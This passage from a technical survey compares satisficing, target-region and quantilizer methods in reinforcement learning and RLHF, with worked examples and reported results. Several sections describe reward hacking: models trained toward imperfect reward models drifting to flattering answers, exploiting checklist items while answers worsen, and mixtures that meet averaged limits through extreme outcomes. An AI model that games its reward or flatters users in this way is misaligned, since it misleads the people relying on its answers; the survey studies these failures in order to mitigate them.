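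With $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and $d$ metrics, the number of episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible distance is of the order

$$\frac{\min(d,S)\,H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2},$$

leaving out logarithms and terms that matter less when $\varepsilon$ is small. Episodes that are twice as long need 16 times as many repetitions. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 3 metrics and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 120 million episodes, so it is more useful for showing how the problem scales than for predicting how long a real system will train. If a list of $d_{\text{lin}}$ features describes the environment linearly, the order is $d_{\text{lin}}^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$, which doesn't depend on the number of states. Exploring without the metrics has a drawback for safety, though, because the agent will try harmful actions as readily as harmless ones. This is acceptable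 in a simulator but not on a real road.

*An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2025) gives an algorithm for steering a system that runs continuously instead of in episodes. After each cycle, the algorithm finds the direction from the current average reward to the nearest point of the region, as in Blackwell's strategy, and adjusts a single policy to earn more reward in that direction. The paper proves that, whatever an opponent does, the long-run distance from the region is at most the remaining errors of the learning process.

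Their test case is a simulated room of 50 square meters with a heat pump, where an opponent controls the outdoor temperature and the number of occupants. The region requires an average comfort violation of at most 0.5 degrees, a humidity violation of at most 0.03 and a cost of at most 0.20 euros per hour. The results after 180 simulated days, averaged over 12 runs, were:

| Method | Comfort violation (degrees) | Humidity violation | Cost (euros per hour) | Distance from the region |
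|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single learner of Misra and colleagues | 0.524 | 0.029 | 0.207 | 0.064 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.612 | 0.020 | 0.195 | 0.116 |
| Older method with 15 learners | 0.658 | 0.036 | 0.209 | 0.209 |
| Maximizing comfort under limits on the rest | 0.804 | 0.012 | 0.201 | 0.316 |
| Ordinary thermostat | 0.003 | 0.190 | 0.115 | 3.208 |

The new algorithm came closest to the region but narrowly missed the limits on comfort and cost. The thermostat did best on both but was by far the farthest from the region, because Misra and colleagues multiply humidity violations by 20. A user who cares little about humidity might prefer the thermostat. The units of the metrics determine which failure the agent corrects first while it is outside the region, but they don't matter once it is inside.

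On day 120 of a separate run, Misra and colleagues switched to a region with stricter limits on comfort and humidity and a larger budget. The algorithm needed no retuning, and the distance to the new region fell again before leveling off. With a fixed set of weights, they would have had to find new weights by trial and error.

Two other methods have similar names but still aim to maximize reward. *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Peng and Zhu, 2020) uses approachability to find the reward-maximizing policy. *Sat-EnQ* (Çiftçi, 2025) first trains agents to be good enough because this makes the later maximization more stable.

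### Planning backwards and acting forwards

The planning algorithm of Dima and colleagues starts at the end of the episode. In a final state, the only feasible future total is zero. For each earlier state $s$ and action $a$, the algorithm combines the feasible sets of the possible next states:

$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(f(s,a,s')+\mathcal{V}(s')\bigr).$$

$\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ contains every expected total that is still possible after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal{V}(s)$ contains all weighted averages of points from the sets $\mathcal{Q}(s,a)$ for the different actions. The calculation requires an environment that never returns to an earlier state, which can be ensured by including a step counter in the state.

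With several metrics, the exact feasible sets can have a very large number of corners, so the algorithm replaces each set with a simplex (an interval for one metric, a triangle for two, a tetrahedron for three). For $d$ metrics, the simplex has $d+1$ corners, and each corner represents the expected totals of one deterministic reference policy. The simplex may leave out much of the feasible set, but everything inside it is feasible. Dima and colleagues prove that if the region is reachable, some choice of $d+1$ reference policies gives a simplex that overlaps the region.

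The case of one metric shows what happens next. Suppose an agent shops for apples on two days and should end up with an expected total between 9 and 11. On the first day it has three options:

| First day | Apples on the first day | Apples on the second day | Feasible expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0 | up to 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Corner shop | 4 | up to 2 or up to 6, with equal chances | 4 to 8 |
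| Market | 10 | up to 10 | 10 to 20 |

The two reference policies are to buy as few apples as possible and as many as possible, which gives a feasible range of 0 to 20. The agent may now pick any action as its free candidate, for whatever reason the designer likes, including safety. Say it picks the corner shop. The target range of 9 to 11 doesn't fit into 4 to 8, so the algorithm shifts it down to 6 to 8. To make up for this, it adds the market as a counteracting candidate and shifts the target range up to 10 to 12. If the agent goes to the corner shop with probability $p$, the average range must stay inside the original one:

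$$6p+10(1-p)\ge 9,\qquad 8p+12(1-p)\le 11.$$

Only $p=0.25$ satisfies both. The agent can choose the corner shop more often if it shrinks the ranges. For example, if it shrinks them to single points, 8 for the corner shop and 10 for the market, $p$ can rise to 0.5. But narrower ranges leave the agent less choice on the second day.

Suppose the agent keeps the wider ranges and the random draw sends it to the corner shop. Its range is now 6 to 8, and the midpoint of 7 lies three quarters of the way from the lowest feasible total of 4 to the highest of 8. The agent carries this fraction over to the next day. It aims for 1.5 apples if the shop has two left and for 4.5 if it has six. Together with the first four apples, the expected total is

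$$4+\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(4.5)=7.$$

The algorithm then restores as much of the range's width as fits, so the agent may buy 1 to 2 apples from the small stock or 3.5 to 5.5 from the large one. The agent can reach a fractional number in expectation by randomizing. These ranges give an expected total between 6.25 and 7.75, which is inside 6 to 8.

With more metrics, the algorithm works the same way but needs one counteracting candidate for each corner of the simplex. For each corner, it finds an action that lies between the current region and that corner. It then shifts and shrinks the region to fit each candidate, and uses a linear program to make the free candidate as likely as possible. Dima and colleagues prove that suitable probabilities always exist, so the agent never runs out of acceptable options halfway through an episode. Unlike ApproPO, the algorithm puts the expected totals exactly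 inside the region if the model of the environment is correct and the initial simplex overlaps the region.

Preparation time for each episode grows linearly with the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. If the region is itself a simplex, choosing an action takes time of the order $d^4|\mathcal{A}|$, multiplied by a factor for numerical precision, where $d$ is the number of metrics and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Increasing the number of metrics from 5 to 10 multiplies the work by up to 16, far less than for the approximate test against an opponent. The number of states doesn't affect the time for each choice.

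Finding the reference policies has no proven time limit. The algorithm picks a feasible point in the region and searches for a policy whose totals lie in a random direction from it. It then aims later searches at the side of the point that the earlier policies don't cover, and stops when the policies' totals surround the point. If the totals were spread evenly in all directions, the expected number of searches would be exactly $2d+1$ for $d$ metrics, or 41 for 20 metrics. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the number also grows only linearly in other well-behaved environments. Their evidence is suggestive, but it comes from random tree-shaped environments with two actions and two possible outcomes at each step, which are far from realistic tasks.

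If the conjecture holds, the planning algorithm could need far fewer passes than ApproPO. ApproPO's bound is of the order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, or roughly 10,000 rounds for an error of 0.01, compared with about seven searches for three metrics. The reference policies are extreme, like those a maximizing learner finds for ApproPO, but the planning agent doesn't have to follow any of them. It can use their totals only to track what remains feasible.

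### Aspirations without a model

An agent without a model could learn the boundaries of its feasible range from experience. Dumas (2023) tried this for one metric in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, an internship project under Heitzig that predates the planning algorithm. He started from Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the expected total $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and normally chooses the action with the highest estimate. His agents instead aim for a given expected total, called the aspiration.

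In the simplest version, the agent aims at every step for a point a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. It minimizes when $\lambda=0$ and maximizes when $\lambda=1$. But a fraction per step doesn't give the same fraction of the overall total. In one of Dumas's examples, the agent must make the right choice twice to earn 20 points, so its expected total is $20\lambda^2$. An agent with $\lambda=0.5$ averages 5 points instead of 10.

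Another approach is to subtract what the agent has received from the desired total and aim for the remainder. This fails if luck takes the agent past its target. For example, an agent that aims for 10 points might receive either 15 or 1 on its first move. After receiving 15, it would have to lose 5 points, which it can't do. After receiving 1, it collects exactly 9 more, so its average total is 12.5 if both first moves are equally likely. Dumas fixes this with aspiration rescaling, which keeps the target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest feasible totals, as the apple buyer does on the second day. He proved that this meets the original target in expectation, as long as the estimates are correct.

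In practice, the estimates were not accurate enough. Dumas trained neural networks on three small tasks: a repeated choice between slot machines, a boat race on a grid and an empty room with an exit. He averaged the results over 10 training runs with 100 evaluations each. Rescaling was unstable, and subtraction came closer to the targets despite its theoretical flaw. The networks underestimated the totals early in training, and an underestimate pushes this kind of agent toward the maximum. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 20 points, but the network estimates 5 and 10. An agent that aims for 10 picks the second action and gets 20. The same error doesn't affect a maximizer's choice, because a maximizer only needs the estimates to be in the right order.

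Dumas then trained two separate networks, one for the lower bound on the totals and one for the upper bound. After 100,000 steps the policies had settled, but the estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling did as well as subtraction on the gambling machines and in the boat race. It still performed poorly in the empty room, possibly because the lower-bound network had mostly learned to stay in a corner and had learned little about the rest of the room. Dumas concluded that the method was not yet stable enough to replace ordinary Q-learning. These are early results on small tasks, but inaccurate estimates are likely to be a problem in larger systems too, because an agent with a target in the middle needs accurate estimates of the totals, while a maximizer only needs to rank its options correctly.

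### Ten cups of tea on average

Even with perfect estimates, an agent with a target of ten cups of tea in expectation can meet it by tossing a coin and making either none or twenty. ApproPO with a maximizing learner produces this kind of mixture. When the weights favor more tea, the learner finds a policy that makes as much as possible, and when they favor less, it finds one that makes none. If the kitchen could produce 10,000 cups, the agent could meet its target by making 10,000 with a probability of 0.1 percent and none the rest of the time. These mixtures can become more extreme as agents become more capable. They can also occur when the agent sees only part of the state, since *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) shows that expected totals still form a convex set in that case.

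The planning algorithm can avoid the problem but doesn't have to. In the apple example, the agent goes to the corner shop a quarter of the time and finds the small stock in half of those cases, so on one trip in eight it comes home with only five or six apples. It could have taken the market as its free candidate instead. After halving the width of the target range, it could aim for 10 to 11 apples there, a range that lies inside the original one and needs no counteracting action. It would then buy ten apples on the first day and at most one more on the second, so every outcome would be acceptable. Both plans have the same guarantee for expected totals.

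*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026), which deals with the flow of containers through warehouses, calls it error cancellation when a mixture satisfies all the limits on average but each policy in it breaks a different one. The paper proposes counting only violations, by replacing each violation $g$ with $\max(g,0)$, so that a surplus in one policy can't make up for a shortage in another. "Always none" and "always twenty" then each have a violation of 10, and so does their mixture. The average violation can be close to zero only if most of the policies come close to meeting the limits, so the designer can select one of them and discard the rest.

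This prevents cancellation between policies but not within one. A single policy that tosses its own coin every morning still makes ten cups in expectation, so it has no violation. To rule it out, the designer has to score each actual outcome before averaging. Misra and colleagues do this for the heated room. Their comfort metric counts the degrees outside the range from 20.5 to 24, so hours that are too hot can't offset hours that are too cold. But good hours can still make up for bad ones, since an average violation of 0.5 degrees allows one hour a day at 8.5 degrees if the other 23 are comfortable.

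Limiting the variance penalizes large deviations more heavily. Making zero or twenty cups by coin toss has a variance of 100, making nine or eleven has a variance of 1, and always making ten has a variance of 0. Dima and colleagues suggest using variance as a criterion for choosing actions. A version that is quick to compute ranks actions by how close their shifted range stays to the current one, so the market (a shift of 1) ranks above the corner shop (a shift of 3). A more accurate version calculates the variance of the final total, but this requires an additional backward calculation to determine how the agent will act in all later states. Either version makes low variance more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

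For a guarantee, the designer can add the squared deviation from ten cups as another metric and require its expected value to be at most, say, 4. The chance of making none or twenty is then at most 4 percent, because either outcome has a squared deviation of 100. But the agent must now keep a running count of cups in its state. If the count can go from 0 to 20, a task with 1,000 states grows to 21,000. With five such metrics it grows to about four billion, so the linear program and the planning algorithm need much more computation. Adding up the variances of several metrics also brings back the need for a common scale, since measuring costs in cents instead of euros multiplies their variance by 10,000. And if the designer asks for the smallest possible variance instead of setting a limit, the agent is optimizing a single number again.

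Dima and colleagues also describe regions that limit the probabilities of events. The user could require at most a 5 percent chance of fewer than eight cups and at most a 5 percent chance of more than twelve. The coin toss fails both limits, but an agent can meet limits like these with a mixture too. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses the fact that a policy whose risk is above the limit can be mixed with one whose risk is below it so that the mixture meets the limit. An agent could follow a safe policy nine times out of ten and one with a 50 percent risk the rest of the time. The overall risk is 5 percent, as the user asked, but the limit doesn't restrict how bad the failures may be, so making 10,000 cups counts the same as making thirteen. A strict limit on every run would rule out such failures, but finding a policy that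 meets two such limits can be NP-hard.

Stricter limits also leave fewer acceptable policies, and sometimes none. If the truck can only drive straight to one village, any policy that gives each village at least 1.5 crates in expectation has a variance of at least 3.75 for each village. A user who sets the variance limit below 3.75 has to drop the 1.5-crate requirement or find another route, such as the slow road, which has no variance.

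## How have target regions been used to train language models?

Most of what users want from a language model, such as helpful and harmless answers, cannot be measured directly, so developers have to learn metrics for it from human judgments. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these judgments into a single reward and trains the model to maximize it. Several research groups have replaced this reward with regions or thresholds, but most of their methods still maximize some quantity.

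In ordinary RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The scores should predict the choices:

$$\mathbb{P}(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

An answer that scores 2 points higher should win 88 percent of its comparisons. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model, which is the policy $\pi$, to maximize

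$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the language model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

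Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a plain answer with a score of 1 and a flattering answer with a score of 2. With a penalty weight of $\beta=1$, the trained model gives the flattering answer 73 percent of the time, and with $\beta=0.25$ it does so 98 percent of the time. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model, but training still favors higher scores, however high the score already is.

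This matters because the reward model only approximates human judgment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against an imperfect reward model and checked the results with a stronger one. Once training had raised the imperfect model's score far enough, the stronger model's score fell. Stock phrases such as "Certainly!" were a common sign of this over-optimization in early chatbots, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the damage increases as the reward model's error grows and as the KL penalty weakens.

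### Stopping where the score stops being useful

Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to raise each reward only to the level beyond which it stops tracking quality. They called this level a proxy point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts their method, constrained RLHF, to a single learned reward model:

1. The developer trains several models to maximize the reward model without any KL penalty, so that they over-optimize on purpose.
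2. A more trusted "gold" model scores their answers, and the developer notes the reward at which the gold score peaks.
3. After several repetitions, the developer takes the most cautious of these levels, $r^*$.
4. The developer trains a new model to reach $r^*$ while staying as close as possible to the reference model.

The last step solves

$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]=r^*.$$

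If $r^*$ is 1.6 in the flattery example, the model should flatter 60 percent of the time. Ordinary RLHF would give the same policy with $\beta\approx2.5$. With one reward model, the constraint therefore lets the developer choose the KL penalty indirectly, by setting a target score and having the algorithm find the penalty that produces it.

Constrained RLHF comes closer to a target region than any other method described here. Once the average score reaches $r^*$, a higher score no longer helps, and $r^*$ is below the highest achievable score, since the unpenalized models exceeded it. Training still minimizes the KL divergence, but this pulls the model back toward a version the developer already had. However, the gold model can also be wrong, and because the target applies to the average score, some answers can still exploit the reward model while others score low.

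A softer version caps the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes PAR, which rewards each answer with the predicted probability that it beats a reference answer. Going from a tie to a 2-point lead in the original score raises this reward from 0.5 to 0.88, while going from a 4-point to a 6-point lead raises it by less than 0.02. A higher score still earns more reward, but the KL penalty soon outweighs the gain.

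Developers can also end training early when they see signs of over-optimization, an approach that the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers. Ending training stops optimization of every metric at once, including those that could still improve. If each reward has its own proxy point, training can stop pushing one reward higher while it continues to raise another.

### One metric to maximize and limits on the rest

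Most later work on constrained RLHF sets thresholds for some metrics and maximizes another. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe a general framework for these methods. In a typical case, the developer maximizes helpfulness, minus the KL penalty, while expected harmlessness must be at least $b$. The algorithm adds the two scores into one reward,

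$$r_{\text{helpful}}+\lambda\,(r_{\text{harmless}}-b),$$

and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during training, much as ApproPO does: up when average harmlessness is below $b$, and down, possibly to zero, when it is above.

Training continues after the model reaches the region, because the model can usually still become more helpful. It keeps changing until more helpfulness would break the harmlessness limit or raise the KL divergence too much. In the fruit example, this is like asking for as many apples as possible for at most ten euros.

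One method in *IR$^3$* (2026) sets a limit on reward hacking. It splits a learned reward into a part that reflects genuine quality and a part that reflects exploits, then maximizes the first while keeping the expected value of the second below a ceiling. The penalty on the second part gets more weight when that value is above the ceiling and less when it is below. This discourages known exploits, but training still rewards any exploit that the split wrongly counts as quality.

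SITAlign, the method introduced in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), applies thresholds while a model writes its answer, without retraining the model. The paper cites Simon's satisficing and first tests whether there is a harmlessness score that is good enough. The researchers generated answers to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and sorted the answers by harmlessness score, which ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers that scored at least −12 to be harmless, so the researchers treated −12 as an acceptable level.

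To choose the next token, which is a word or part of a word, SITAlign takes ten candidates from the language model. It samples possible continuations of each and estimates the helpfulness and harmlessness of the finished answers. The chance of choosing token $z$ is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{BL}}(z)\,\exp\left(\frac{Q_{\text{helpful}}(z)+\lambda\,Q_{\text{harmless}}(z)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{BL}}$ is the original model's probability and each $Q$ is an estimated final score. A quick approximation gives the weight $\lambda$, since solving for it exactly at every token would take too long. Users can change the threshold from one request to the next, which would be expensive if each change required new training.

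The researchers mainly compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding (MOD), which combines several models using fixed weights. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and the researchers scored each method by how often its answers won or tied. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SITAlign met the harmlessness threshold of a 50 percent win-or-tie rate and beat MOD by 22.3 points on helpfulness. MOD did better on harmlessness, as one would expect, because SITAlign trades harmlessness above the threshold for helpfulness.

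This tradeoff is useful if the threshold is right, but it is an odd kind of moderation from a safety point of view, because harmlessness stops counting once it is good enough while helpfulness has no upper limit. The threshold also applies to an expected score, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

### Winning often enough on every criterion

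The methods above need a score for each answer, but *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) works directly with comparisons. People judge which of two policies is better on each criterion, and the metric for that criterion is the share of comparisons a policy wins. The target region contains the acceptable combinations of win rates, such as at least 40 percent for comfort and at least 40 percent for speed.

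A policy succeeds if its win rates lie in the region against every possible rival, including rivals that randomize. Such a policy may not exist, so Bhatia and colleagues define the Blackwell winner as the policy whose largest distance from the region, over all rivals, is as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\max_{\pi'}\operatorname{dist}\bigl(P(\pi,\pi'),S\bigr).$$

Here $P(\pi,\pi')$ is the list of $\pi$'s win rates against $\pi'$, and $S$ is the region. The Blackwell winner has to be chosen once, whereas the agent in Blackwell's game can correct its average over many rounds.

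Suppose one self-driving car is always more comfortable, another is always faster, and a tie counts as half a win. Compared with the comfortable car on comfort, a policy that picks each car half the time ties half the time and loses otherwise, so its win rate is 25 percent. Its win rate against the fast car on speed is also 25 percent. Any other mixture has a lower win rate in one of the two comparisons, so no policy can meet the 40 percent target in both, and the even mixture is the Blackwell winner. If the user had asked for only 20 percent in each, any policy that picks the comfortable car between 40 and 60 percent of the time would have been acceptable.

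As in Simon's scheme, the regions have minimums but no maximums, which makes sense for win rates. Bhatia and colleagues prove that every weighted combination of criteria corresponds to some region of this kind, but that some regions have a Blackwell winner that no weights single out.

They tested the idea on five simulated driving policies. Fifty people compared every pair for aggressiveness, predictability, speed, caution and collision risk, and also said which they preferred overall. One policy, C, won overall and under all nine sets of weights tried. They then computed Blackwell winners for two regions chosen before the data came in, and 41 people compared these with the original policies. Of these people, 71 percent preferred C to the first winner. The second winner mostly switched between C and another policy, E, and 66 percent preferred it to C.

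Whether the method beat C or lost to it therefore depended on the choice of region. The statistical evidence for the second winner is also weak. Its p-value was 0.0298, but the researchers had two chances to beat C, and a standard correction for two tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The result narrowly misses that threshold.

The method can't compare every answer a language model might give, because the number of comparisons it needs grows with the square of the number of answers. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an algorithm called PROSPER. Another language model judges the answers, using a checklist for each prompt. Such judges can be inconsistent, preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward model can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. In the paper's tests, judging each checklist item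 separately reduced the number of cycles but didn't eliminate them.

Zhang and colleagues start from a region in which the model wins at least a share $p$ of comparisons on every item, where $p\ge\tfrac12$. A rival can always copy the model and hold it to exactly one half, so the model's lowest win rate can't exceed $p$. Its largest distance from the region is therefore $p$ minus its lowest win rate. Since the constant $p$ doesn't affect which model is best, they drop it and maximize the lowest win rate. PROSPER's formula therefore has no level that is good enough, unlike the car example, where a range of policies would have been good enough with a threshold of 20 percent.

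An unrestricted rival could make every model look bad, and training one would be expensive. Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize the rival for moving away from the reference model. The best rival then has a simple formula, and the goal becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_k\,-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\left(-\frac{P_k(\pi,y'\mid x)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $P_k(\pi,y'\mid x)$ is the model's win rate on item $k$ against the answer $y'$. The expression after the minimum is an average that gives extra weight to the reference answers that are hardest to beat. Suppose there are two equally likely reference answers. On accuracy, the model beats them 90 and 30 percent of the time, and on clarity it beats each 55 percent of the time. The ordinary averages are 60 and 55 percent, so clarity looks worse. With $\beta=0.1$, the score for accuracy falls to 37 percent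 because of the one strong rival, and accuracy becomes the item to improve.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. The current model and the reference model both answer every prompt.
2. The judge compares their answers on each checklist item.
3. For each prompt, PROSPER finds the item with the lowest score.
4. It rates the answers by how well they do on that item, with more weight on strong rivals.
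5. It adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. This is a regression problem, in which the change in log probability between two answers should match the difference in their ratings.

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They compared PROSPER with RLCF, which combines the checklist scores into a weighted sum, and with two simplified versions of PROSPER. One asks the judge for a single overall verdict, and the other always uses the reference model as the rival. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks, and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects for judges' preference for long answers:

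| Method | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B | Length-controlled, 3B | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Length-controlled, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.6 | 24.1 | 12.8 | 42.4 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 22.8 | 26.2 | 11.6 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, single verdict | 22.9 | 24.7 | 7.4 | 44.2 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, fixed rival | 25.1 | 34.8 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
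| PROSPER | 26.0 | 35.8 | 20.9 | 49.2 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER clearly beats RLCF, but separate criteria explain only part of the gain. On AlpacaEval, the 7B version with a single verdict does as well as the one with separate criteria, so the improvement there must come from other parts of the method. Separate criteria matter more on Arena-Hard and for the smaller model. On five other benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, the average fell from 72.6 to 71.7 for the larger model and from 65.6 to 64.7 for the smaller one.

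These benchmarks measure the quality of answers, not whether the model avoids extremes, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models can learn to meet the literal requirements of a checklist while their answers get worse overall. Training a model to raise its lowest-scoring item prevents it from neglecting one criterion to score well on another, but still rewards it for exploiting whichever item is lowest.

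### Steering toward a region of rewards

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, stay closer to Blackwell's strategy. Their metrics are learned rewards, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, each with a KL penalty subtracted. The region contains every vector of expected rewards $z$ with no negative entry and

$$\left(\sum_i\alpha_i z_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}\ge c,$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are the importance weights and $c$ is the required level. The exponent $\rho\le1$ controls how far one reward can make up for another. With two equal weights, $c=0.5$ and $\rho=1$, a model with a reward of 0 for helpfulness needs 1 for harmlessness. With $\rho=0.5$ it needs 2. As $\rho$ goes to minus infinity, both rewards have to reach 0.5.

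In each round, the weights again point from the current average toward the nearest point of the region, and the algorithm looks for the policy that maximizes the weighted reward. In theory, the algorithm then averages the policies from all rounds. The same steps work when several groups of users have different regions.

In the practical version, Xiong and Singh train one model for each reward and then combine the models with multi-objective decoding (MOD). For each possible answer, MOD raises each model's probability to the power of that model's weight and multiplies the results, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If one model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and each model has a weight of 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38. Changing the region changes only the weights, so the models don't need retraining.

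They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for seven rounds. When harmlessness and helpfulness had equal weights, the final distance from the target region was 0.015, compared with 0.103 for MOD with fixed weights. When helpfulness had nine times the weight of harmlessness, the distance was 0.229, compared with 0.808 for MOD. The advantage was much smaller for harmlessness and humor, where fixed weights did slightly better in one of five settings.

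In another test, the only goal was to make the lowest reward as high as possible. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the new method's lowest reward was 0.034, compared with −0.135 for an older method, max-min RLHF. On harmlessness and humor, the older method did better, with 1.146 compared with 1.097.

In principle, the algorithm can stop once it reaches the region, because its distance from the region is then zero. But no method reached the region in the ten settings with $\rho=0.5$ and a single region, so these tests don't show how a model behaves inside it. Xiong and Singh also note that aiming for the region amounts to maximizing again if $c$ is the highest level any policy can reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) makes the same point about choosing between slot machines.

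The practical version also has no moderate models to choose from, because if the separately trained models are optimal, every model that MOD can build from them maximizes a weighted sum of the learned rewards minus the KL penalty. The region only determines which of these models the user gets. In the truck example, equal weights give all mixtures the same score. For a language model, mixtures can score differently even with equal weights, because the KL penalty is smaller for those closer to the reference model. This makes balanced behavior easier to find, but that behavior still comes from maximizing a trade-off between the rewards.

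### From convex sets to neural networks

Like the guarantees for Blackwell's strategy and ApproPO, Xiong and Singh's theorem applies to an average over rounds. A company could store every version of a language model and pick one at random for each conversation, but this would be expensive, and companies normally deploy only the last version.

Li and colleagues show that the last version can be far from the solution even when the average is close. In a simple example, one player changes $x$ to increase $xy$ while the other changes $y$ to decrease it, and the solution is $x=y=0$. With a step size of $\alpha$, they move to

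$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\alpha x_t.$$

The pair circles the solution, and every step multiplies its distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. If $\alpha=0.1$ and the pair starts at a distance of 1, it is 1.64 away after 100 steps, while the average of all its positions is about 0.26 away. In constrained RLHF, the policy and the weight $\lambda$ can oscillate in a similar way. The weight rises until the model is harmless enough, overshoots, and then falls until the model is too harmful again.

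To fix this, they predict the next step of both players and use the prediction to correct the current one. They prove that the last version then converges to the best policy if the algorithm can choose any probabilities for the answers. With a neural network, it only gets close, and the remaining gap depends on errors in the estimates and on which policies the network can represent.

Neural networks cause this difficulty because the policies they can represent don't have to form a convex set. Choosing randomly between two models is a valid policy, but averaging their parameters generally gives a model that behaves differently from that random choice. Training can also stall at a point where no small change to the parameters helps, even though a much better model exists.

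PROSPER's guarantee has similar conditions. It assumes that the available policies form a convex set and that the regression in each round is accurate. After $T$ rounds, one of the trained models is then within a distance of order

$$\sqrt{\frac1T}+\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

of the best achievable value. The regression error is $\varepsilon$, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the best policy makes any answer more likely than the reference model does. If some answer has to become a million times more likely, the regression error must be about $10^{-8}$ to bring the second term down to 0.1. For long answers, where even good ones have tiny probabilities under the reference model, $C$ could be far larger.

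Paxton (2026) concludes in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* that Blackwell's convergence result doesn't directly apply to neural policies. The theorem assumes a convex region and exact best responses, while developers train these policies with approximate, learned estimates of value. Extending the result to such policies is an open problem. Paxton also notes that widely deployed RLHF systems don't use approachability algorithms.

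Solving the mathematical problem wouldn't necessarily produce a model that accepts a good-enough answer. Paxton describes the target region in this line of research as the Pareto frontier of human preferences, where no preference can be satisfied better without satisfying another less. Reaching this target means finding one of the best available trade-offs, but a user with a modest request might accept many answers that fall short of it.

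## How much safety comes from choosing at random among the good options?

An agent whose region leaves many acceptable actions still needs a rule for choosing among them. The planning algorithm of Dima and colleagues leaves the choice to the designer, while constrained RLHF stays as close as it can to the reference model. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed ranking the actions that a person might plausibly take, keeping the best few percent, and picking one of them at random. An agent that follows this rule is called a quantilizer. Taylor proved a limit on its expected harm that holds even if the ranking ignores that harm completely.

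### Drawing from the top tenth

A quantilizer needs a base distribution $D$, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted behavior, a score $U$ for ranking the actions, and a fraction $q$. It then works as follows:

1. It sorts the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. It goes down the list and adds up the base probabilities until they reach $q$.
3. It draws one of the listed actions, with probabilities proportional to $D$.

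An action above the cutoff therefore has probability $Q(a)=D(a)/q$, and an action below it has probability zero. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part of its probability above the cutoff counts.) With $q=1$, the quantilizer samples from the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks toward zero, it becomes a maximizer that can only choose actions with nonzero probability under $D$. A program can approximate a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ by drawing 1,000 actions from $D$, scoring them all, and picking one of the best 100 at random.

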